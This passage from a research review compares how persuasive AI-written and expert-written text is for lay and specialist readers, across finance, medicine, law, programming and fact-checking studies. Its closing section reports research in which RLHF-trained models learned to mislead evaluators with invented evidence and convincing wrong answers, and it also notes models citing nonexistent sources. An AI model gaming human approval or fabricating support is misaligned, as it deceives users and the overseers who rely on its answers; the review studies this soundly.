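The difference by knowledge is 6.3 − (−3.6) = 9.9 percentage points. Among the three professionals with more than ten years of experience, GPT-4 trailed by 5.6 points. These numbers aren't comparable with the 1.6 points from the policy conversations, because they measure changed decisions rather than shifts on an attitude scale.

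The students changed their predictions more often than the professionals after reading GPT-4's reports but less often after reading the analysts' reports, so there is little sign that the students were more easily persuaded in general. GPT-4's lead across all participants was small, at 2.4 points. Of the three claims, the results best fit the one that AI's advantage over human writers depends on readers' knowledge.

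Participants' explanations suggest a reason. The professionals wanted to know whether a company's results had surprised the market, and the analysts' reports often covered this. The students paid more attention to simple figures, such as whether earnings per share had risen since the last quarter, and GPT-4's reports emphasised those. This fits the theory that informed readers respond more to the quality of arguments. But GPT-4 wrote its reports from a transcript of the call, while an analyst would normally also know what the market had expected. A model with access to market forecasts might have done better with the professionals.

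### The effect of a promotional tone

The reversal depended on whether Takayanagi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write as a financial analyst or as a stock promoter. The next table shows the two kinds of report separately. Its GPT-4 figures are simple averages of the published figures for reports that predicted a rise and reports that predicted a fall.

| Share who changed their prediction (%) | GPT-4 as analyst | GPT-4 as promoter | Professional analyst |
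|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30.9 | 30.9 | 25.0 |
| Professionals | 15.2 | 34.1 | 28.3 |

The promotional tone made no difference to how often students changed their predictions, but it more than doubled the rate among professionals. When GPT-4 wrote as a promoter, it led the human analysts by about 6 points in both groups, so its lead barely varied with readers' knowledge. When it wrote as an analyst, it led by about 6 points among students but trailed by 13 among professionals, a difference of about 19 points.

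The professionals changed their predictions most often after reading the texts with the strongest sales pitch, which counts against the idea that experts resist AI text because they see through its style. The sample was too small for the exact numbers to mean much, but the increase among professionals was statistically significant (P = 0.04) in the researchers' own analysis. They hadn't designed the experiment around this comparison, so it would need to be repeated.

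The professionals weren't better protected from bad advice either. After reading the neutral summaries, students and professionals both predicted the direction of the share price correctly about 61% of the time. After reading the reports, the students were right 46% of the time and the professionals 45%. These figures combine reports by GPT-4 and by human analysts, so they don't show which kind lowered accuracy more.

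### Ratings of the reports

Participants also rated each report from 1 to 5, and the two groups disagreed more clearly on these ratings. For being convincing, students gave the reports GPT-4 wrote as an analyst an average of 4.13 and the human analysts' reports 3.22. Professionals gave GPT-4's reports 2.80 and the human analysts' reports 3.48. The table shows GPT-4's lead on each of the four ratings.

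| Rating | GPT-4's lead among students | GPT-4's lead among professionals | Difference by knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 0.91 | −0.68 | 1.59 |
| Useful | 0.63 | −0.81 | 1.44 |
| Logical | 0.72 | −0.57 | 1.29 |
| Grammatical | 0.52 | −0.13 | 0.65 |

A difference of 1.59 is very large on a scale that spans only four points. The difference is smallest for grammar, which readers can judge without knowing anything about finance.

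Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that ratings match decisions, because each group changed its predictions more often after the kind of report it rated more highly. This holds when GPT-4's reports are averaged together, but not for professionals reading its promotional reports. They rated these less convincing than the human analysts' reports (2.95 against 3.48), yet changed their predictions more often after reading them (about 34% of cases against 28%). Judging by the ratings alone, the professionals would seem resistant to GPT-4 in either style.

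Members of the same group also often disagreed about how convincing the reports were. Agreement was 0.11 among students and 0.32 among professionals, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### How much the finance experiment can show

The result for decisions could easily be due to chance. Takayanagi and colleagues analysed each group separately and found no significant difference at the 5% level between the reports GPT-4 wrote as an analyst and those by human analysts, among either students (P = 0.42) or professionals (P = 0.095). A rough calculation from those two results gives a P value of about 0.07 for the difference between the groups.

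Even that is too favourable, because it treats every prediction as independent although only 13 people made them. If one of the five professionals particularly disliked GPT-4's writing style, that person could shift the result for the whole group. The difference in ratings is much larger relative to the noise, but it comes from the same 13 people.

To save money, the researchers also narrowed 234 company calls down to 75. They used a computer model that predicts share prices and kept the calls for which its prediction changed after it processed the report. This selection probably made the reports more influential than usual, and it may have favoured either GPT-4 or the analysts.

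Every participant, student or professional, had a perfect score on a test of financial literacy, so the experiment compares people with a good knowledge of finance to people who also have years of practice. It doesn't show how GPT-4's reports would affect someone who doesn't know what earnings per share are. Such a reader might be even more impressed by them than the students were, or might not understand either kind of report well enough to change her mind.

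GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its disadvantage among professionals may not hold for newer models. In the policy conversations, newer models were more persuasive than humans with both less informed and better informed people. But the better informed people were members of the public, not specialists, so these results don't show whether a newer model would out-persuade a professional analyst when the readers are also professionals.

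## How laypeople and specialists rate AI-written answers

In the finance experiment, students found GPT-4's reports more convincing than human analysts' reports, while professionals found them less convincing. Researchers in other fields have also asked people to rate AI-written answers, usually without measuring whether the answers changed anyone's mind. When laypeople don't know who wrote an answer, they tend to rate AI-written answers above those by doctors, lawyers and fact-checkers, and specialists often agree.

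Laypeople might prefer an AI answer because it is clearer or more complete, or because they miss its errors. If the woman near the chemical plant rates the model's post higher than the toxicologist's, her rating alone doesn't show why. To find out, researchers need questions with known answers, or specialists who check the responses, ideally without knowing who wrote them.

### Accurate and inaccurate medical answers

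Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that people had asked and doctors had answered on a telemedicine website. Four physicians judged whether the AI answers were accurate, and the researchers classed 56% as accurate and 44% as inaccurate. They counted an answer as inaccurate if most of the physicians chose "maybe" or "no", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong.

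In the main experiment, 96 laypeople each rated ten answers from a pool of 90 without knowing who had written them. Doctors had written 30 of the answers, and AI had written 30 accurate ones and 30 inaccurate ones.

| Average rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (% of ratings) | 81 | 95 | 87 |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
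| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The accurate AI answers did significantly better than the doctors' answers on everything except whether people would follow the advice. The inaccurate ones were significantly easier to understand than the doctors' answers and otherwise did about as well.

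Both clarity and missed errors seem to explain why people preferred AI answers. Missed errors can't explain much of the preference for the accurate AI answers, so people probably liked those for their clarity. But if people had noticed the errors in the inaccurate AI answers, they should have rated those answers below the doctors' answers, and they didn't. They called the inaccurate AI answers valid 8 percentage points less often than the accurate ones. The 95% interval for that gap, estimated from the published P value for the comparison with doctors, is roughly −2 to 18 points, so people may have noticed some of the errors or none.

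The doctors' answers weren't a very demanding benchmark. They averaged 47 words, and some were hard to follow. One doctor told a football player that the tape on his fingers "should not roll or be too tight are be too sticky".

The classification of AI answers as inaccurate may also be too harsh. The physicians who classified them knew that AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues asked three of these physicians to rate the doctors' answers as well, and the three rated the AI answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who didn't know which answers came from AI, found no significant difference on any of these measures. Some of the "errors" that laypeople missed may therefore have been ones that physicians noticed only because they expected AI to make mistakes.

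### Specialists who prefer AI

If specialists who don't know the source also prefer the AI answers, laypeople's preference for them is less likely to come from missing errors. For *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery from German patients. GPT-4o and two specialists answered them, and 189 patients compared the answers without knowing who wrote them. Overall, 64.9% preferred the AI answers, 18.5% preferred the physicians' and the rest had no preference.

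The AI answers scored 1.1 points higher out of 5 for completeness and 0.9 higher for empathy, but only 0.2 higher for clarity. They were more than twice as long, averaging 607 characters against 262, which probably helps explain why patients found them more complete.

For easy questions, a third specialist, who also didn't know the source of each answer, gave the top quality score to 90% of the AI answers and 62% of the physicians' answers. For questions of medium difficulty, the figures were 83% and 61%. This specialist thought 13 AI answers and nine physician answers needed correcting, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One of the 13 was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. The patients seem to have read the answers after these corrections, so errors they missed can't explain much of their preference.

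The study's detailed results don't support the statement in its abstract that patients with less education preferred AI more strongly. AI led by 0.9 points among patients with the lowest school-leaving qualification, by 1.2 to 1.3 points among those with higher ones, and by 0.9 points among university graduates. Education also isn't a measure of topic knowledge, so a stronger preference among less educated patients wouldn't by itself support the common claim about AI text. People who have had weight-loss surgery, or are considering it, may know a lot about it whatever their schooling.

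Specialists have preferred AI-written answers in other fields too. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists both rated AI answers to mental health questions above those of licensed therapists. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters made more than 1,200 evaluations of advice on personal problems posted on Reddit, and rated advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human comments. They suspected that the AI advice was AI-written much more often than they suspected this of the human comments, but this didn't reduce their preference for it. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost every measure, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily get better ratings.

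That study compared AI answers with answers from Reddit users rather than professionals. *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions* (Ren and Sun, 2026) compared AI answers with search engine answers, and experts gave them median quality ratings of 4.0 and 3.5, respectively. Neither result shows whether specialists would prefer AI answers to their colleagues' answers.

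Specialists don't always rate AI-written answers higher. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians who didn't know the source rated 25 human-written and 75 AI-written reports on complex medical questions. They gave the human reports significantly higher scores for reliability, clarity and new information, although the overall median was 4.0 for both. Specialists may rate AI answers higher only on routine questions. That would fit with Vedder and colleagues' results, in which a specialist found no significant difference in quality on the hard questions, though there were only 13 of those.

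### Legal advice and reasoning

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, gave people in the UK 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property. Each person read nine answers by GPT-4o and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Among the 50 who didn't know the source, the AI advice averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A repeat with 78 people found a smaller gap, 7.08 against 6.82. Another 50 people who knew the source of each answer rated the two about equally (7.42 and 7.30).

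The researchers didn't check whether the advice was correct, so their results don't show why laypeople preferred AI. Some of the answers suggest that laypeople could have missed important problems. In one case, a council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on a plain timber one. The AI answer recommended doing what the council wanted. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless special rules apply, as in a conservation area. Someone who knows no planning law could easily find the AI answer sensible without noticing what it left out.

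Some of the AI answers also began with phrases such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". Schneiders and colleagues left these in for the first two experiments and removed them for a later one, in which 110 people tried to tell the sources apart and did slightly better than chance. The phrases may have made the AI advice look more trustworthy in the earlier experiments, though they appeared in only three of the 18 cases.

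*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, after seeing an AI model's answer. The questions have known right answers. Some people saw only the model's answer, while others also saw an explanation by an expert or by AI.

| What people saw | Agreed with AI when it was right (%) | Recovered when AI was wrong (%) | Correct overall (%) |
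|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| With an AI explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

These figures imply that the AI's answers were right 60% of the time, so people who read its explanations did better than the AI. They also recovered from more of the AI's errors after reading the explanations, so the explanations did not work mainly by making wrong answers look right. People rated the AI's explanations as clearer than the experts', and in this case the higher rating went with a real benefit.

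Even so, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors. LSAT questions also test reasoning more than legal knowledge, so a careful reader can check an explanation against the question, which the woman reading about exposure limits cannot do.

### Programming answers

Programmers can often check an answer by running the code. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions. The model was GPT-3.5, so this error rate is no guide to current models.

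Twelve programmers, mostly students, then compared human and ChatGPT answers to up to eight questions. They could run the code and search the web, but they had only 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's.

Kabir and colleagues found that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that programmers preferred were wrong, but this doesn't show that programmers are drawn to wrong answers. ChatGPT's answers were wrong for five of the eight questions randomly sampled for the programmers, so if they had picked their favourites at random, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. They preferred a ChatGPT answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance.

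Errors didn't seem to put participants off much when they liked an answer. Overall, they failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and readable solutions had misled them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise.

Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between programmers' familiarity with a topic and whether they missed errors. This is weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference, because the sample was very small and the programmers rated their own familiarity. They could also skip questions on topics they didn't know, so the people most likely to miss an error in an answer may not have rated it.

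### General explanations

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published one of the first large comparisons, *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, within months of ChatGPT's release. They asked volunteers which of two answers, one by ChatGPT and one by a person, would be more helpful to them. The volunteers chose ChatGPT's answer for 57% of the English questions and 54% of the Chinese ones, but for only 23% and 30% of those about medicine.

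The study calls these volunteers "experts" because they used ChatGPT often. They weren't doctors or lawyers, so their ratings don't show what specialists thought of the answers. The volunteers who had never heard of ChatGPT tried to identify its answers but didn't rate their helpfulness.

Guo and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did badly in medicine partly because its answers were long. Its English answers averaged 210 words, compared with 93 for the human ones. The German patients preferred the longer AI answers, but even those were short, at about 600 characters. People may want more detail than a busy doctor gives but less than ChatGPT gave in 2023.

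A newer study, *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025), compared AI and human articles of similar length, averaging 334 and 351 words. It paired articles by GPT-4 and two smaller models, explaining whether claims about COVID-19 were true, with articles by professional fact-checkers on the same false claims. Ninety-nine Americans each compared five pairs, 495 comparisons in all, without knowing that AI had written any of the articles.

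Participants preferred the AI article in about 62% of comparisons on each of three questions: which article had clearer language, which gave all the necessary information, and which was more persuasive. On necessary information, they preferred the human article in 30% of comparisons and had no preference in the rest. More educated participants were no less likely to choose the AI article. For the same question, each step up in education multiplied the odds of a stronger preference for AI by 1.12 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.37).

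These people were judging whether an article contained everything they needed to know, which is hard without already knowing the subject. Zhou and colleagues didn't check the facts in the AI articles. They mention that the models sometimes cited sources incorrectly or cited ones that don't exist, and that these citations still made the articles seem professional. So missed errors may explain some of the preference.

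Matching the lengths may also have favoured AI. The human articles averaged 765 words in the full collection, but the researchers used only those of 250 to 400 words, and a fact-checker's short articles may not be their most thorough.

### Whether laypeople and specialists judge by the same standards

If laypeople miss problems that specialists notice, the two groups should also disagree when AI wrote all the answers. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested this with 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. In each field, ten specialists and ten laypeople chose between two answers to a question, one by GPT-4o and one by the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also judged the answers.

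Laypeople agreed with the AI judge 80% of the time in both dietetics and mental health. Dietitians agreed with it 64% of the time and psychologists 60%, while random choices would give 50%. Specialists agreed with each other more often than with the AI judge, 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health.

The gap between laypeople and specialists is less certain than reported. The percentages are consistent with counts of questions rather than individual ratings, so 80% probably means 20 out of 25 questions, 64% means 16, and 60% means 15. Across both fields, that is 40 out of 50 for laypeople and 31 out of 50 for specialists. With these counts, the difference would be only borderline significant, although Szymanski and colleagues report a P value below 0.0001.

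The specialists' explanations are better evidence that the standards differ. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. The AI judge often missed problems like this and tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the specialists often wanted shorter answers that wouldn't overwhelm a patient. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar pattern in law. GPT-4o and a human committee gave AI-written exam papers similar marks for style, but GPT-4o largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found.

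In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians clearly rated ChatGPT highest on most measures, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management* found a similar pattern within each model's answers. Doctors scored accuracy significantly higher than every other quality, such as completeness, but the scores from relatives of sick children didn't differ significantly between qualities.

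In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while laypeople rated ease of understanding, usefulness and trustworthiness. The ratings suggest that laypeople form a general impression of an answer and specialists judge its parts separately, but the groups may also have differed because they rated different qualities. Answers can be equally easy to understand and still differ in accuracy, so the laypeople didn't necessarily miss anything.

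None of these comparisons between AI models shows whether laypeople favour AI over human writers more than specialists do. Testing that would require both groups to rate the same AI and human answers, as the students and professionals did in the small finance experiment.

Ratings can show where laypeople and specialists disagree, but they don't show that lay readers changed their beliefs. A high rating may not even affect whose help people want. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, people rated the AI answers higher on every quality but still strongly preferred to get help from a human therapist.

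## Which features of AI text make it persuasive

Readers may like AI answers because they are long, clear or confident, and any of these features could also make the answers more persuasive. But a feature would widen AI's advantage among less informed readers only if it works better on people who can't check the content. Researchers have measured several features like these, but mostly without separating readers by what they know.

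### Length and speed

The most obvious difference between AI and human persuaders is how much they write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an article from the University of British Columbia, describes a similar gap in conversations with GPT-4, which wrote eight sentences for every two a human wrote. GPT-4 also made more arguments and gave more practical help, such as the names of vegan brands.

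The UK experiments tested whether length and speed matter by randomly assigning some participants to an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Models keep to word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day. For instance, if replies had averaged 61 words halfway through the experiment, a limit of 41 words for the second half would have brought the overall average to the target of 51.

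| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Replies per conversation | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | 37 | 0 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 4.6 | −4.1 |

The debaters' 4.6 claims are an estimate, based on the researchers' report that coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%.

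The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the assignment was random, this is strong evidence that AI's lead over the debaters depends on writing more, writing faster or both, but it doesn't show which. Long replies contain more information, but instant replies may leave people less time to think of objections. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test one AI that writes long replies slowly and another that writes short replies quickly. Of the two, only length could make a social media post more persuasive, because the post is already written when people see it.

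Participants' ratings suggest that information matters more than rapport. The restrictions lowered ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much participants learned by about 12 points out of 100 each. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the AI understood them fell by only 6 or 7 points.

### The number of claims

The researchers suggest that AI persuades better because its long replies contain more facts. They used an automated system to count fact-checkable claims in 13 groups of conversations, such as those with coached debaters, and found that groups with a higher claim density had larger persuasive effects. A straight line fitted to the 13 group averages, with claims on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in effects ($R^2$ = 0.89).

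The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is unlikely to be luck, since even with only 13 averages, the 95% interval for $R^2$ runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.97. But we can't conclude from the averages that making more claims causes more persuasion, because nobody randomly assigned how many claims each persuader made. A persuader who knows a subject well will cite more facts, but will probably also choose better arguments and answer questions better. If only the choice of arguments mattered, the groups with more claims would still have larger effects, and the 13 averages would still lie close to a line.

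An $R^2$ of 0.89 across groups doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why one person changes her mind and another doesn't, because group averages also leave out differences between individuals.

When the researchers analyzed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more strongly related to persuasion, so it is less likely to be only a stand-in for length. But it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their facts better, or made up for having fewer in some other way.

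In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 1,290 Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 argue against it. They varied the content of GPT-4's messages by giving it different instructions for randomly chosen groups. With the standard instructions, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When GPT-4 had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

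Another group talked to a version instructed to be as brief as possible. It wrote about half as many words as the standard version (588 against 1,226) and made a third fewer claims (17.7 against 26.2), but belief still fell by 13.8 points, which was not significantly different from the drop with the standard version.

So content clearly matters, but a moderate cut in the number of claims made no detectable difference. This is consistent with the UK results, where AI made about three times as many claims without restrictions as with them and was 4.2 points more persuasive. If the extra claims caused that difference, and persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, cutting claims by a third would reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points.

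In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, a single message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation (95% interval 58% to 101%). Facts can therefore persuade people without back-and-forth, which makes the result more relevant to posts. But GPT-5.2 wrote each message to address the recipient's own reasons for believing the theory, whereas a post addresses everyone who sees it.

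It isn't clear whether a large number of claims is especially persuasive to people who know little. The researchers behind the UK experiments give three possible reasons why more claims persuade better:

- Each claim may add a little.
- A longer list is more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person.
- People may treat the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

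The last of these is a cue in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, so it should work best on people who can't judge the arguments. The first two could also work better on less informed people, if better informed people have already heard most of the claims. Costello and colleagues found no sign of this. People who said they had often heard arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as others did. But the 95% interval allows a moderate difference, and having heard arguments against a theory is only a rough measure of knowledge.

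AI may also be making more claims than it used to. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made 2.01 fact-checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in a 2025 study that used the same persuasion instructions. The most obvious explanation is that the 2026 study used a newer model, but it didn't test the two models side by side.

### False claims

Making many claims is easier if they don't have to be true. After each conversation in the UK experiments, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims also correlated about as strongly as accurate ones with how much people felt they had learned and how far they changed their minds.

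This suggests that most people can't spot false claims in a conversation like this, and there is little reason to expect people who know less than average to do better.

But the researchers didn't report this correlation separately for people who knew more and less about the issue, and a minority could notice a lot even though the average is low. For example, if one participant in ten knew the issue well, and the correlation between suspicion and actual inaccuracy was 0.5 in that group, the overall correlation would be only about 0.05 if the other nine noticed nothing. Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would also make people look worse at spotting false claims than they are.

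Readers who miss false claims are vulnerable to human persuaders too. Missing them would therefore increase AI's lead among less informed readers only if AI made more false claims than people do, or gained more from them. In the UK experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so whether false claims increase AI's lead probably depends on the model.

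The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues hints that knowledge protects people from AI persuasion in particular. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Before this happened, quiz takers followed Claude 72.6% of the time, and afterwards 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

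People who know some of the answers can notice when the AI makes a mistake and trust it less afterward, while people who know none of them can't. The evidence for this is weak, because Liu and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis in advance and quiz takers were following Claude less as the quiz went on anyway.

### Ease of reading

Text that is easy to read may seem more credible. *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read, liked better* reports four experiments that compared messages by GPT-4o with messages by ordinary people. In the first two, readers found the AI messages easier to read, liked them more and thought they were more likely to be true, although the human messages were objectively easier to read. The pattern held in the third, which matched the messages for objective reading ease, and in the fourth, which also matched their arguments.

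Researchers suggest that AI text may persuade readers by being unusually easy to follow. People constantly predict what comes next as they read, and language models write in a similar way, by predicting each next word.

Another possible reason is that measures of reading ease miss much of what makes a text clear. A common one, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

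$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's messages scored 8.2 on a readability formula and the human ones scored 3.5, with higher scores meaning harder text. Claude's sentences averaged 10.9 words and the human ones 5.4, which accounts for nearly half of the gap. The formula doesn't measure whether one sentence follows from the last, so a muddled message in short words scores as very easy.

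AI text can also be easier to read than expert writing by these measures. Markowitz (2024), in *From Complexity to Clarity*, took 800 papers from a scientific journal that asks authors for a short summary for non-specialists. He had GPT-4 write its own summaries from the abstracts, with the same guidelines. Common words made up 75.5% of GPT-4's summaries, compared with 69.8% of the scientists', and GPT-4's summaries scored as more readable.

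In one of his experiments, 274 people read some of the summaries. They thought the writers of the GPT-4 versions were more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. In another, people who read GPT-4's versions understood the science better and could describe it in more detail.

The theory of reception and acceptance implies that clearer writing could increase AI's persuasive lead among less informed readers by helping them understand the argument, which is different from being taken in by a smooth style. This could happen even if the AI's text were completely accurate.

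This is plausible but untested, because neither project measured whether AI text changed more opinions, and neither separated readers by topic knowledge. For the credibility experiment, Markowitz chose the five pairs of summaries that differed most in their use of common words, so the effect of a typical pair is probably smaller.

### Expressed confidence

Liu and colleagues linked part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders to how confident it sounded. They counted "maximizers" (words that express an extreme degree, such as "completely" and "totally"), milder "boosters" such as "deeply", and "hedges" such as "maybe". Claude used more maximizers than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them.

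The researchers estimated how much of the lead ran through maximizers by multiplying two numbers, how many more of them Claude used and how much further people followed a persuader for each extra one:

$$0.15 \times 10.4 \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

In an analysis of several features together, maximizers accounted for 1.4 points (95% interval 0.7 to 2.7) of a lead of about 8 points. Boosters and hedges did not contribute significantly.

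The number of words was also no longer significant in that analysis, but its estimated effect was 4.8 points, more than three times the estimate for maximizers. The interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so length could explain most of Claude's lead or none of it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did not find that confident wording explained AI's lead. The AI models used fewer maximizers and boosters than the human persuaders, and also fewer hedges. Accounting for all three didn't reduce AI's lead.

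The two results differ partly because the models wrote differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more maximizers than its human rivals, and the newer models used fewer, so maximizers can't have helped the newer models in the same way. The tasks also differed. Human persuaders in the quiz wrote only about 14 words per question, and someone choosing between two trivia answers might reasonably treat "I'm absolutely sure" as evidence. Such certainty is much weaker evidence about whether a policy is good, and people in the UK experiments also had many facts and arguments to consider.

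The quiz may be closer to the question of whether tap water is safe, which also has a right answer that most readers can't check. If confident wording helps AI persuade anyone, it is probably readers like these. But the evidence that it helps is thin. DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude and was less persuasive. Liu and colleagues warn that they only counted words and ignored context, so "I'm not completely sure" would count as a sign of conviction. Claude's maximizers may also have occurred alongside some other feature that made its writing persuasive.

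### Arguing back

Who people think they are talking to can also affect how persuasive a message is, even when the words don't change. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some people that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but an AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's opinion.

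People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had a fixed position or couldn't really hold an opinion. People seem to have defended their own view less because they saw little point in trying to change the AI's mind.

This can't explain AI's lead in the UK conversations, where nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI. It could add to AI's lead when people know they are talking to an AI, as chatbot users do. It probably matters less for posts. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labeling short written messages as AI-generated did not significantly change how persuasive they were.

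Readers' tendency to argue back less against AI might even make its lead smaller among the less informed. In Wood's experiment, students who recalled more of their own past actions on an issue wrote more objections to a message about it. People who know a lot about a topic therefore have more objections to hold back than people who know little when they decide that arguing with an AI is pointless. Tomaino doesn't report results by how much participants knew, and the questions were matters of opinion on which most people have some experience.

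### Training on human approval

AI text may have persuasive features because developers train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher.

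Correct answers tend to score well when raters can check them, but when raters can't, an answer that only looks correct scores just as well. Training on those scores can then make the model more convincing without making it more accurate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected small language models on two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with access to the story. In the other, a model wrote computer programs, and programming students had ten minutes to test each one. After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their work, although it was barely more correct, and accepted far more wrong answers.

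| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (pp) | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Before training, the story model often invented irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself halfway through an argument. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent. One invented set of statistics persuaded an evaluator that a wrong answer was right.

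In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the story task. The reward model was never given the story, so it had no way to determine which answer was correct. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which in more than 85% of cases wasn't enough to work out the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and instead learned to write answers that sounded correct.

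Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on approval can encourage models to mislead people, but think Wen and colleagues greatly overestimated how much this happens in ordinary training.

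The flaw makes the original result a poor guide to ordinary training, but the result is still useful for showing what happens when the judge of an answer can't check it. The reward model could score correct answers higher when it had the story, but without the story it was in much the same position as a reader who knows no chemistry and has to judge a post about exposure limits by how it sounds.

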